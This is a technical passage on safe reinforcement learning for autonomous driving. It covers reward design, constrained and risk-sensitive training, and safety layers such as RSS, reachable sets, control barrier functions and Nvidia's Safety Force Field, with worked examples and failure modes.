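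Some popular algorithms also add a bonus for random behaviour to keep the policy exploring. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove that no finite penalty gives exactly the safe policy when this bonus is present. The probability that the trained policy picks an action falls exponentially with the gap between that action's score and the best score. If the bonus has a weight of 1, an action that scores 10 points below the best is about 22,000 times less likely than the best one. A car facing that choice ten times a second would take the bad action roughly every 37 minutes. A larger penalty makes this rarer but never impossible. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action is safe, so the car can take that action every time instead of choosing randomly. The bonus also has an advantage. In a small grid world with a cliff, policies trained with a larger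 bonus kept further from the edge, although they took longer to reach the goal.

### Progress points only for safe driving

A designer can avoid adding up progress and safety by paying for progress only when the driving was safe. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, do this for a model with 4 billion parameters that takes in a front camera image, the car's own motion and its recent path, and outputs a path for the next four seconds. The model first learns by imitating people. Next comes a correction stage, which collects the model's own collisions and road departures, finds a similar human path that would have been safe in the same scene, and trains the model to produce that path. Reinforcement learning follows, with this reward for each path:

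R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)S + 0.25FP

F is 1 if the car causes no collision, stays on the road and keeps an adequate time to collision, and 0 otherwise. S runs from 0 to 1 and measures the safety margins and how late any violation occurs. P measures progress, also from 0 to 1. An unsafe path has F = 0 and scores S, which is at most 1. A safe path scores 2 + 0.5S + 0.25P, which is between 2 and 2.75, so no amount of progress can lift an unsafe path above a safe one. S still provides a training signal when every attempt fails, because a late or slight violation scores more than an early or severe one.

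Sun and colleagues tested several versions on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which the other vehicles do not react to the car. The scores in this table are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Staying on the road | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 |
| Imitation and corrections | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 |
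| The same, then the benchmark's own score as reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 |
| The same, then the layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 |
| Imitation, then the layered reward, no corrections | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 |

The third and fourth rows are the fair comparison of rewards because both start from the same model. Training on the benchmark's score increased progress but also collisions, while the layered reward reached the same progress without the added collisions. The differences are small and reported without error margins, but the layered reward did better on all three safety scores.

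In the last row, the layered reward without the correction stage raised progress from 81.1 to 88.8 but lowered the collision score from 98.6 to 97.8. So a reward that ranks every safe path above every unsafe one can still produce a driver that collides more often. This may be partly because F treats a collision, a road departure and a short time to collision as equally bad. The car stayed on the road more often in this version, and under this reward, one fewer road departure fully offsets one more collision.

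The ranking also applies only to single paths whose outcome the simulator has already computed. A policy has to choose before the outcome is known, so training averages its score over the possible outcomes. Suppose that passing the lorry earns P = 1 and staying behind earns P = 0.6, and that the safety score S is 0.8 without a crash and 0.4 with one. A safe pass then scores 2.65, staying behind scores 2.55 and a crash scores 0.4. If a car may be hidden beyond the crest of the hill and the pass ends in a crash with probability q, pulling out scores 2.65 − 2.25q on average. This is higher than 2.55 whenever q is below 4.4%, so the highest-scoring policy would pull out even if up to about one attempt in 23 ended in a crash. Raising the bonus for safe paths from 2 to 2,000 would cut this to about one in 20,000, but the designer would again be choosing how much weight to give a crash.

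Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, multiply where others add. Their reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 if the car follows a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if the car breaks it. A collision or another major infraction ends the drive. T is an extra penalty of 1 point for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise.

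This design mainly reduces hesitation. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with the reward of Roach, an earlier planner, which adds up points for speed, position and heading. Cars trained on the Roach reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because they would be rewarded for standing still during the next red light. When the team averaged each network update over 1,024 samples instead of 256, which should make learning steadier, the Roach reward's driving score in CARLA fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. On many routes the cars did not drive at all, since a stationary car still scored well on position and heading. The same change raised the multiplicative reward's score from 21 to 38.

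Large batches let the team train in many simulators at once, and the policy scored 64 after training on 300 million samples. The team's reproductions of Roach and Think2Drive, another learned planner, scored 22 and 7. A rule-based planner that received extra information about each test scenario scored 73. The policy also scored above 90 out of 100 on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded everyday traffic, the best result for a learned planner at the time. In all these tests, the policy had perfect knowledge of its surroundings. It completed 82% of the route on average in CARLA.

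The crash penalty, T, is only 1 point. A car that crashes halfway along its route scores 49 points and a parked car scores 0, so the reward ranks the crash above staying parked and fails the comparison that Knox and colleagues use. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small on purpose, so that the policy doesn't learn to stay parked while it is still a bad driver. Most of the punishment for a crash is the progress the car can no longer make, which shrinks as the car nears the end of its route. A crash loses the car 91 points after 10% of the route but only 6 after 95%. If a car with 5% left is stuck behind an obstacle, trying to squeeze past raises its expected score unless the chance of a crash is at least five in six.

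### A limit in place of a price

*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps safety out of the reward and measures it as a separate cost. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while its expected cost stays under a limit:

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ κ

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and κ is the limit. If each crash costs 1, a limit of 0.00001 allows one crash in 100,000 drives. The designer states an acceptable crash rate instead of guessing which penalty would produce it.

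Many algorithms solve this by turning the limit back into a penalty with a weight that adjusts itself. The weight λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training raises J_R − λJ_C, and after each batch it updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − κ))

where η is a small step size. If the policy crashes too often, λ goes up, and if the policy is safer than it needs to be, λ comes down.

We can apply this method to the lorry example, where the bold driver crashes once in 10,000 opportunities and the cautious driver once in a million. If the limit is one crash in 100,000, the bold driver scores best at λ = 0, but its crash rate is ten times the limit, so λ rises. Above about 1,900, the cautious driver scores better. Its crash rate is only a tenth of the limit, so λ falls until the bold driver scores better again. The best policy under the limit is a random mixture that drives boldly at about 9% of opportunities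 and cautiously at the rest. It completes 82% of overtakes, slightly more than the cautious driver alone.

At the λ where training should settle, however, both drivers and every mixture of them score the same, so training has no basis for choosing 9% bold over 0% or 100%. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-state example. The standard theory guarantees that, at the right λ, at least one of the best-scoring policies meets the limit, but others may break it or be needlessly cautious. These ties occur only when the limit allows some risk, but under a limit of zero a car would have to stay parked.

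Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested five constrained algorithms on recorded traffic from Waymo and nuPlan, replayed in a simulator with vehicles that react. The reward terms were progress, lane-keeping and arrival. The cost was 2 for each step in which the car was in a collision or off the road. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier as described above. TRPO-PID also adjusts a multiplier, but uses a controller that responds to how quickly the cost is changing as well. CPO is designed to keep every update within the cost limit, OnCRPO switches to reducing the cost whenever the policy exceeds the limit, and P3O adds a penalty only for the excess.

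They also trained each algorithm with an extra input, a learned prediction of how many steps remain before the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead. This input is meant to let the policy drive less timidly when it predicts no violation soon. The table gives results on 1,000 test scenarios, without the prediction and then with it.

| Algorithm | Waymo: average cost | Waymo: reached destination | nuPlan: average cost | nuPlan: reached destination |
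|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

The prediction improved both measures on both datasets only for P3O. On nuPlan it more than doubled the cost for TRPO-PID and OnCRPO. The lowest average cost on either dataset was 1.15, while replays of the recorded human drives had costs of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not give a number for the limit, so the results don't show which policies met it. Training ran for only 3.84 million steps, and longer training might narrow the gap to the human drives.

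A limit on the average also doesn't control how the cost is spread across drives. On Waymo, PPO-Lagrangian with the prediction had an average cost of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 7.13. Since no drive can have a negative cost, a small share of very bad drives must account for most of the total. A policy that drives perfectly on 999 routes but crashes every time at one crossroads could meet a limit of one crash in a thousand drives.

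The average cost also depends on the traffic in which it is measured. The OnCRPO policy trained on nuPlan without the prediction had an average cost of 1.56 on nuPlan and 7.61 when Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested it on Waymo scenarios.

Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, apply the limit at every decision. They built the system at Nuro, a self-driving company. A model trained by imitation proposes several paths, and two learned estimates rate each one. Q_task predicts the future reward and Q_risk predicts the future cost, such as the chance and severity of a collision. The car then follows this rule:

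- If at least one path has Q_risk ≤ ε, choose from those paths by Q_task.
- If none has, choose the path with the lowest Q_risk.

Under this rule, good driving elsewhere cannot make up for a dangerous overtake. The estimate for the crossroads where the car always crashes would be above ε on every visit, so the car would have to act differently there. To avoid sudden changes of behaviour near the threshold, Booher and colleagues also divide Q_task by a number that grows with Q_risk. This works as intended only while Q_task is positive, because dividing a negative value by a larger number raises it.

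The rule still doesn't guarantee safety. Q_risk is an average over what other drivers may do next, and a small risk that the car accepts repeatedly adds up. If ε allowed a 1% chance of a crash at each junction and the car took that full risk each time, it would have a 63% chance of crashing within 100 junctions. Q_risk is also a network that has to learn from rare crashes, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, just like the policy. Booher and colleagues pass the penalty for a crash back through many earlier steps at once during training so that the network learns more from each crash. When every path is over the threshold, the car takes the least risky one, which may still be dangerous.

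Booher and colleagues report in a Nuro blog post that, in simulation on Waymo data, the system had a much lower collision rate than the imitation model whose paths it was choosing from. It left the road slightly more often, which they tentatively attribute to how the imitation model generates paths. In Nuro's own simulator, it again had fewer collisions than imitation alone, and it made better progress when it could also choose paths from a rule-based source. Nuro has also driven the system on real roads, but the post gives selected examples from those drives rather than crash rates. In one example, the car creeps forward before crossing a junction where the other traffic doesn't stop, which suggests that a risk limit need not make a car drive too cautiously.

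### Scoring the worst outcomes

The trainer can also replace the average with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which averages only the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks toward 0, it approaches the worst outcome.

Suppose a car comes up behind a lorry in one of five equally likely traffic situations. Policy A always overtakes at once, and policy B waits for a long gap.

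| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Situation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| Policy B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A averages 4 and B averages 2.8, so ordinary training would choose A. The worst 40% of outcomes are the two lowest scores. These are −20 and 10 for A, averaging −5, and 2 and 2 for B, averaging 2, so training on CVaR with α = 0.4 would choose B. At α = 0.8, CVaR excludes only each policy's best score and both average 2.5, so B has the higher CVaR for any α below 0.8.

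The trainer doesn't need to sort the outcomes. An equivalent formula is

CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − E[max(0, z − R)]/α }

where z acts as the cut-off between the bad outcomes and the rest. Drives that score above z have no influence beyond that, and each point below z counts 1/α times. For policy A with α = 0.4, the best z is 10, and the formula gives 10 − (0.2 × 30)/0.4 = −5, as before. Training can adjust z along with the policy.

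CVaR makes a crash count for more, by a factor of up to 1/α, but it does the same for other bad outcomes, so it can favour never overtaking over cautious driving. In the earlier example of the bold and cautious drivers, with a crash at −1,000, the bold driver has the highest CVaR for any α above about 11%. Below that, both drivers score less than zero and never overtaking is best. The cautious driver isn't best at any α, because it already stays behind at 20% of opportunities, and those zeros are among its worst outcomes. With a crash at −10,000, the cautious driver is best for α above about 21%, and never overtaking is best below that. The designer still has to choose the penalty for a crash, and now has to choose α too.

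CVaR doesn't solve the variance problem caused by rare crashes either. With α = 1%, it scores the policy on only the worst 10,000 of a million drives. If almost no batch contains a crash, training will mostly correct drives that were slow or uncomfortable.

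## How does a separate layer decide whether an action is safe?

All the training objectives above score a policy over many drives. Several times a second, a safety layer receives one proposed action and must determine whether the car can carry it out and still avoid a crash afterwards.

A safety layer on the car only has to deal with the situation the car is in. Engineers could in principle do without the layer by checking the policy in advance for every traffic situation, but Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, points out that there are far too many situations and that every update to the policy would require a new check.

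The layer consists of a monitor, a fallback manoeuvre and an intervention rule. The monitor measures risk as a safety margin, a number that is higher when the car is further from danger. Some monitors calculate the margin from a formula, and others simulate the next few seconds. The intervention rule sets the minimum margin and determines what happens below it.

### Why a short look ahead is not enough

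A monitor must check more than whether the car is safe now. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that breaks no limit at the time can still lead to one of the irrecoverable states described earlier.

Many monitors simulate what an action will lead to. Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts the car's state at each of a fixed number of future steps. It rejects the action if the car comes too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road at any step, or if the time to a collision becomes too short.

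A safety layer that checks a fixed time ahead can still intervene too late. Suppose a car is driving at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 30²/(2 × 4) = 112.5 metres to stop. A monitor that checks only for collisions within the next three seconds will first detect this one when the obstacle is 90 metres away. If the car brakes at that moment, it will still hit the obstacle at about 48 km/h. Checking further ahead would fix this case but not every other one. It is more reliable to require that the simulated path ends somewhere safe.

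### The verified-stop argument

Suppose the layer always keeps one complete plan in memory that ends with the car safely stopped. It can then keep the car safe indefinitely with the following procedure:

1. The car begins with a verified plan. If it is parked, the plan is to stay parked.
2. At each decision, the layer builds a new plan, which consists of the proposed action for one time step followed by a controlled stop. It checks the whole plan for collisions.
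3. If the new plan passes, the car carries out the proposed action, and the layer keeps the stop that follows it as the stored plan.
4. If the new plan fails, the car carries out the next part of the stored plan. The rest of that plan still ends in a verified stop.

The car starts with a verified plan, and steps 3 and 4 each leave it with one, so by induction it always has one. The proof requires no assumptions about the policy, so it holds even if the policy proposes random actions.

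The proof holds only if the layer checks the stored stop against everything other drivers might do, within stated limits, and not just against the most likely prediction, because the car may carry out the stop after they have done something unexpected. The car must also be able to brake as hard as the plan assumes.

Ending a plan at a standstill is not always safe, for example when the car is halfway past a lorry. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, describe a more general requirement, that the plan must end in a set of states where the fallback can keep the car safe indefinitely. For an overtake, that set could include following the lorry at a safe distance or driving well ahead of it in the lane that local law requires.

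Kim and colleagues also show that the timing of the switch to the fallback matters. The procedure above switches after one time step, as in a method called *model predictive shielding*. A car that is nearly past the lorry may fail this check because braking immediately would leave it in the oncoming lane. It might pass the check if it could carry on for two seconds and then pull in. Another method, *gatekeeper*, tries many switching times and keeps the latest one that gives a valid plan. It accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, because one step is among the switching times it tries.

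Kim and colleagues compared model predictive shielding with gatekeeper in simulation, running five randomized trials of each task. In one task, a robot had to get down a narrow hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, repeatedly came through. The robot could hide in a side pocket. Model predictive shielding left the robot's own controller in charge 55.3% of the time but kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it never reached the goal. Gatekeeper left the controller in charge 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached the goal. In the other task, a car was driving in a clear motorway lane, and its fallback was to move to an empty lane further over. Model predictive shielding sometimes triggered this lane change because of a vehicle in the lane between, although the car could safely have driven straight on. The car's own controller was in charge 67.5% of the time with model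 predictive shielding and 100% with gatekeeper. Both tasks used ordinary controllers rather than learned policies, but the layers would work the same way with a learned policy.

### Four ways to intervene

The layer can respond to an unsafe proposal in several ways. Suppose the car is closing in on the lorry, the monitor calculates that the car must decelerate at 1 m/s² or more, and the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s².

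| Intervention | What the layer does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unsafe options beforehand | Lets the policy choose only from safe accelerations | −2 m/s², if the policy prefers it to the other safe options |
| Replace the action | Discards the proposal and uses a simple car-following controller for this step | −1.5 m/s² |
| Move to the nearest safe action | Changes the proposal as little as possible | −1 m/s² |
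| Switch to the fallback | Starts the verified stop | −4 m/s², until the car stops or a new plan passes |

Removing unsafe options beforehand is simplest when the policy chooses from a short list. The Tartu policies, for example, choose from 91 combinations of steering and acceleration. A layer could check all 91 before each decision and set the probability of the unsafe ones to zero. The policy would then choose the most probable of the remaining actions, so the car would still benefit from what the policy had learned. If a policy can output any number in a range, the layer has to calculate which part of the range is safe. Krasowski uses lists for high-level decisions and continuous ranges where the vehicle needs its full freedom of movement.

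A safety layer needs a second controller to replace an action that its monitor rejects. In the layer that Tsai and Hariri tested, this is a cautious controller that follows the lane and reduces speed. The policy proposes another action at the next step and regains control as soon as the monitor accepts one.

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, often called *projection*, preserves most of the policy's original action. *SEO* (2023) describes one such filter for steering, which uses the distance and angle to an obstacle to correct the steering angle if necessary. When the layer can adjust both steering and braking, the designer also has to define "nearest". Steering two degrees further left or braking 1 m/s² harder may each make an action safe, and the layer needs weights to compare the two changes.

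The fallback is the last resort because it is the only option the layer has already verified to the end. A layer can combine it with the other options, for example by first looking for the nearest safe action and starting the fallback stop if there is none.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The monitor still needs a definition of a safe action. One of the best-known is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed RSS, which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into distances that a computer can check.

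The simplest rule sets how closely one car may follow another, based on a worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes at an assumed maximum rate. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may be accelerating during that time, and then brakes more gently than the car ahead.

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. For the car behind, we also have to add the distance it covers during the response time ρ. Subtracting the distance that the car ahead covers gives the minimum gap:

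d_min = v_r ρ + ½a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)²/(2a_own) − v_f²/(2a_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_accel is the highest acceleration during the response time, a_own is the rear car's guaranteed minimum braking, and a_front is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s².

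| Part of the calculation | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car during the response, at its starting speed: 30 × 0.5 | 15 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating: ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car braking from 31 m/s: 31²/(2 × 4) | 120.125 m |
| Front car braking from 30 m/s: 30²/(2 × 8) | −56.25 m |
| Minimum following distance | 79.125 m |

The car must therefore stay about 79 metres behind, which is 2.6 seconds of driving. Most of that distance comes from assuming that the car ahead can brake twice as hard. If the rear car were also certain to brake at 8 m/s², 19 metres would be enough.

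The calculation only compares where the two cars stop, but it also rules out a collision on the way. Once the rear car is faster than the front car, it stays faster until it stops, because it brakes more gently. The gap shrinks from then on, so it is smallest either at the beginning or when both cars have stopped.

If the gap falls below the minimum, RSS requires a *proper response*. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a_accel during its response time. It must then brake at a_own or harder until the gap is safe or the car has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is too small. This response serves the same purpose as the verified stop, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by the same kind of induction that a car following the rule never runs into the one ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification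 of RSS, contains separate safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and in opposite directions.

RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance. Two cars must be far enough apart that a small gap would remain if both drifted towards each other during their response times and then steered to end the drift. A situation counts as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Two cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, so they only have to keep a safe sideways distance.

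The layer can check these rules against one nearby vehicle at a time and then apply the strictest limit on acceleration. This works because the rules for following another vehicle never require a car to speed up. If a car also had to accelerate away from a tailgater, that requirement could conflict with braking for the vehicle ahead, and the layer would have to consider all the vehicles together.

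The minimum distance between two cars approaching head-on is the sum of the distances each needs to respond and stop. In the overtaking example, the car and the oncoming vehicle are both travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s. If both have the same response time and acceleration as before and brake at 4 m/s², they need about 97 metres each, or 195 metres in total. The oncoming vehicle is 300 metres away, so this rule alone would let the car pull out. About two seconds later, with the car still alongside or behind the lorry, both drivers would have to brake. They would stop without colliding but end up facing each other in the same lane, much like the standoff in the Tartu experiments. To prevent this, the layer also has to check that the car can finish the overtake or drop back.

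With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never *causes* a crash, though it may still be in one. They give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with vehicles on all sides, which can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. If another driver breaks the rules, the car must still avoid a collision when it can do so without causing another. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, this can mean veering into the next lane to avoid an object that suddenly appears, even if that breaks a rule about lane markings.

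Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* says that the rules work with any driving policy and guarantee that the car will never cause an accident. The proof shows that the car's decisions will never cause one, if its assumptions hold. But the layer also relies on measurements of other vehicles' positions and speeds, and the proof about following distances doesn't cover errors in those measurements.

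### Reachable sets

RSS judges safety from a few distances. A more general approach is to calculate everywhere another vehicle could be at each future moment, which is called its *reachable set*. The car's planned path is safe if it never overlaps with any other vehicle's reachable set.

The calculation starts with limits on what the other driver can do. Suppose the oncoming vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake by up to 8 m/s² or accelerate by up to 2 m/s². Its front must then be somewhere in these ranges:

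| Time from now | Least distance travelled | Greatest distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 21 m | 26 m |
| 2 s | 34 m | 54 m |
| 4 s | 39 m (stopped) | 116 m |

The layer calculates a similar range sideways and adds the vehicle's length and width, along with the possible error in the measured position and speed. Checking only separate moments could miss a collision between them, so the layer also calculates the range of positions over whole time intervals. Between 2 and 2.5 seconds from now, for example, the front of the vehicle is between 34 and 69 metres from where it started.

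The exact area a vehicle could reach can be hard to calculate, especially on curved roads, so the layer uses a simpler shape that contains all of it and may also include places the vehicle could never reach. The extra area can make the layer reject a safe action, but never accept an unsafe one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a small version of this method where two routes cross. They calculate how far sideways each vehicle could move before it stopped drifting, and require the resulting strips of road to stay apart.

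The whole overtake takes seven seconds, during which the car travels 175 metres. If the oncoming vehicle accelerates as hard as the limits allow, it covers 224 metres in that time, so the gap at the start must be at least 399 metres. With a gap of 300 metres, the two could meet after 5.4 seconds, so the layer rejects the plan. It might still let the car move out briefly to look past the lorry, as long as the car had a verified plan to drop back in.

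The guarantee is only as reliable as the limits it assumes. Krasowski distinguishes *hard* guarantees, which always hold, from *probabilistic* ones, which allow a small chance of failure. Without a firm limit on how far another vehicle might deviate from the prediction, only a probabilistic guarantee is possible. But with wide limits, reachable sets grow quickly and can soon cover the whole road.

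### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* takes a different approach and limits how quickly the car may use up its safety margin. The designer chooses a function h of the car's state that is positive when the car is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe. The layer accepts only actions that satisfy

ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A simple choice is α(h) = kh for some positive number k. The margin may then shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so a car that starts with a positive margin never crosses the boundary.

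If the proposed action breaks this condition, the layer finds the closest action that meets it:

minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

As before, u_nom is the proposed action and u is the action the car carries out. For a broad class of vehicle models, ḣ changes in proportion to the steering, braking or acceleration, and a computer can solve this kind of problem many times a second.

For example, let the car be doing 25 m/s behind the lorry, which is driving at a steady 16.7 m/s. The designer wants a gap of at least two seconds of driving, so h = d − 2v, where d is the gap in metres and v is the car's speed. The gap changes at a rate of 16.7 − v, so with k = 0.5 and an acceleration of a, the condition is

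16.7 − v − 2a + 0.5h ≥ 0

Suppose the policy wants to accelerate by 1 m/s². The result depends on the gap:

| Gap | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 30 | 3.3 m/s² | Accelerates by 1 m/s², as proposed |
| 70 m | 20 | 0.8 m/s² | Accelerates by 0.8 m/s² |
| 60 m | 10 | −1.7 m/s² | Brakes by 1.7 m/s² |

The car slows gradually as it approaches the lorry and doesn't need a sudden stop.

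The hard part is choosing h. If the lorry were a stationary obstacle and the car were doing 30 m/s, the same function would reach zero at 60 metres and then require braking of 15 m/s², which an ordinary car cannot manage, so the optimization would have no solution. As Kim and colleagues explain, a rule about distance alone doesn't guarantee that the car can obey it.

They describe a solution that uses the fallback to define the margin. The layer simulates the fallback from the current state and sets h to the smallest safety margin along that path, including the margin at its end. If h is positive, the fallback works from that state. The car takes the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the fallback available, rather than carrying out the fallback itself. In the tests described above, this method interfered more often than the other two, leaving the controller's action unchanged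 only 28.8% of the time in the hallway and 60.8% on the motorway. However, an interference could be as small as a slight change in steering.

### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the chip company Nvidia's own method for the layer. It gives every road user a *safety procedure*, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while straightening out or following the lane. It also assumes a limit on how hard the car can brake. The car's *claimed set* is the space it could pass through, and when, if it braked anywhere between that firmly and the assumed limit. When two claimed sets are about to overlap, each road user must do at least as much to reduce the overlap as its safety procedure would.

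Under this rule, a car behind another has to brake, but the car ahead doesn't, because slowing down would only increase the overlap. If another car cuts in from the right, the car may brake or swerve left but may not steer right. Claimed sets don't grow while a car carries out its safety procedure, so if every car starts its procedure before the sets overlap, the sets will never overlap. Nistér and colleagues say they have proved this mathematically.

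Nvidia's method is close to RSS but treats response time differently. When one car follows another, both at 30 m/s and with the braking rates used earlier, the claimed sets touch at a gap of about 56 metres, compared with 79 metres under RSS. The Nvidia rule concerns when the car starts to brake, so a developer has to add distance for the time the car's sensors and computers need.

Nistér and colleagues consider sideways and lengthwise movement together, which they argue lets a car edge diagonally into a slow, crowded lane before it is clear of the vehicle behind, either sideways or lengthwise. At blind corners, the layer slows the car enough to allow for someone coming round at a reasonable speed. To handle perception errors, they suggest calculating the limits from three independent perception systems and accepting only actions that a majority of them would allow.

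The Safety Force Field deliberately leaves out most traffic law. A car that stops in the middle of a junction complies with it, even though the car blocks everyone else. Another layer handles traffic lights and rights of way, so that a misread sign can't switch off basic collision avoidance.

### Putting the limits in the planner

All the methods so far can check a plan the policy has already made. The 2016 design by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead builds the limits into the planner that turns the learned Desires into a path.

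The planner gives each possible path a penalty that grows as its speed or lane position gets further from the learned part's targets. Giving way adds no penalty if the car reaches the point where the paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. If it would arrive only 0.2 seconds after, the penalty is 0.3, the shortfall in seconds. The planner multiplies each penalty by a weight, adds them up and looks for the path with the lowest total.

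The safety limits are separate from this sum, and they rule out any path that breaks them, however low its total. A poor choice of Desires can therefore make the car slow or uncomfortable, but it can't make the planner accept a path that breaks the limits. If the learned part's Desires place the car ahead of a van and there isn't room, the planner can search for another path, perhaps behind the van. A layer that receives only one finished path would have to reject or adjust it.

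Safety then depends on the planner's limits instead of on the learned part, and the 2016 limits were weak. They covered only the next second and used a single predicted path for each vehicle. The cars in the example drove at about 16 m/s, so each would need four seconds and 32 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². A path could meet every limit for one second and still end too close to a stopped vehicle to avoid it. The verified-stop argument would apply only if the planner also limited where the path ends, for example by requiring the RSS following distance.

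## When does a safety layer fail or get in the way?

The proofs above depend on assumptions about the sensors, other road users, and the car's own brakes and tyres. When one of these assumptions fails, the layer keeps accepting and rejecting actions as before, but it no longer guarantees safety. Borquez and Fisac (2026) add in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* that the car generally can't detect when this has happened.

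A designer can guard against false assumptions by choosing more pessimistic ones, but a layer that accounts for everything that might go wrong will hardly let the car move.

### Objects in the wrong place, or missing

The layer checks each proposed action against an estimate of the car's surroundings, so a dangerous action can pass if the estimate is wrong. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calls this a silent failure, because the software keeps running and reports no error. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a quarter-second delay and a 20-centimetre margin. If its view is obstructed and it can count on only 0.8 metres being clear, it should not go ahead. But if the layer is using an out-of-date map that shows an empty aisle, the stopping-distance check passes and the robot drives on.

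The same can happen on the road if the safety layer uses the policy's list of detected objects, because neither can respond to an object missing from that list. Adding a margin for measurement error, as the reachable-set method does, works when the sensors put an object in the wrong place but not when they miss it entirely, because then there is no measurement to add a margin to.

### What a shorter following distance risks

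In the earlier motorway calculation, both cars were driving at 30 m/s, and the rear car, which could brake at 4 m/s², had to stay about 79 metres behind. If the designer assumes that it can brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls from 120 metres to 80, and the minimum gap falls to about 39 metres. The shorter gap makes it much easier for the car to drive in traffic, because other drivers will often pull into a 79-metre gap, and each time the layer has to slow the car until the gap is long enough again.

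Suppose the rear car's tyres are worn and it can actually brake at only 4 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 64 km/h. A gap of 39 metres is still enough unless the car ahead brakes harder than about 4.7 m/s². That rarely happens in ordinary traffic, so the wrong braking figure could go unnoticed for months.

Underestimating the delay has a similar effect. If the car takes one second to respond instead of half a second, the minimum gap at 4 m/s² grows from 79 metres to 103. A car that still keeps 79 metres could hit the one ahead at about 50 km/h.

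Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the RSS formula in a project funded by Intel, which was running RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye. They explain that no single braking figure is right, because ice, a downhill slope, a bend, hot brakes or a splash of water on the brakes can all weaken braking. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip, for example if the one ahead brakes on a cleared strip of tarmac while the one behind is on the ice beside it. And the car ahead can stop faster than any assumed braking limit if it hits a fallen boulder.

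The table gives some of their results for two cars travelling at 25 m/s with a half-second response time. Braking is in units of g (9.8 m/s²), and each distance is the worst case for its range.

| Hardest braking by the car ahead | Own braking 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | Own braking 0.3–0.4 g | Own braking 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |

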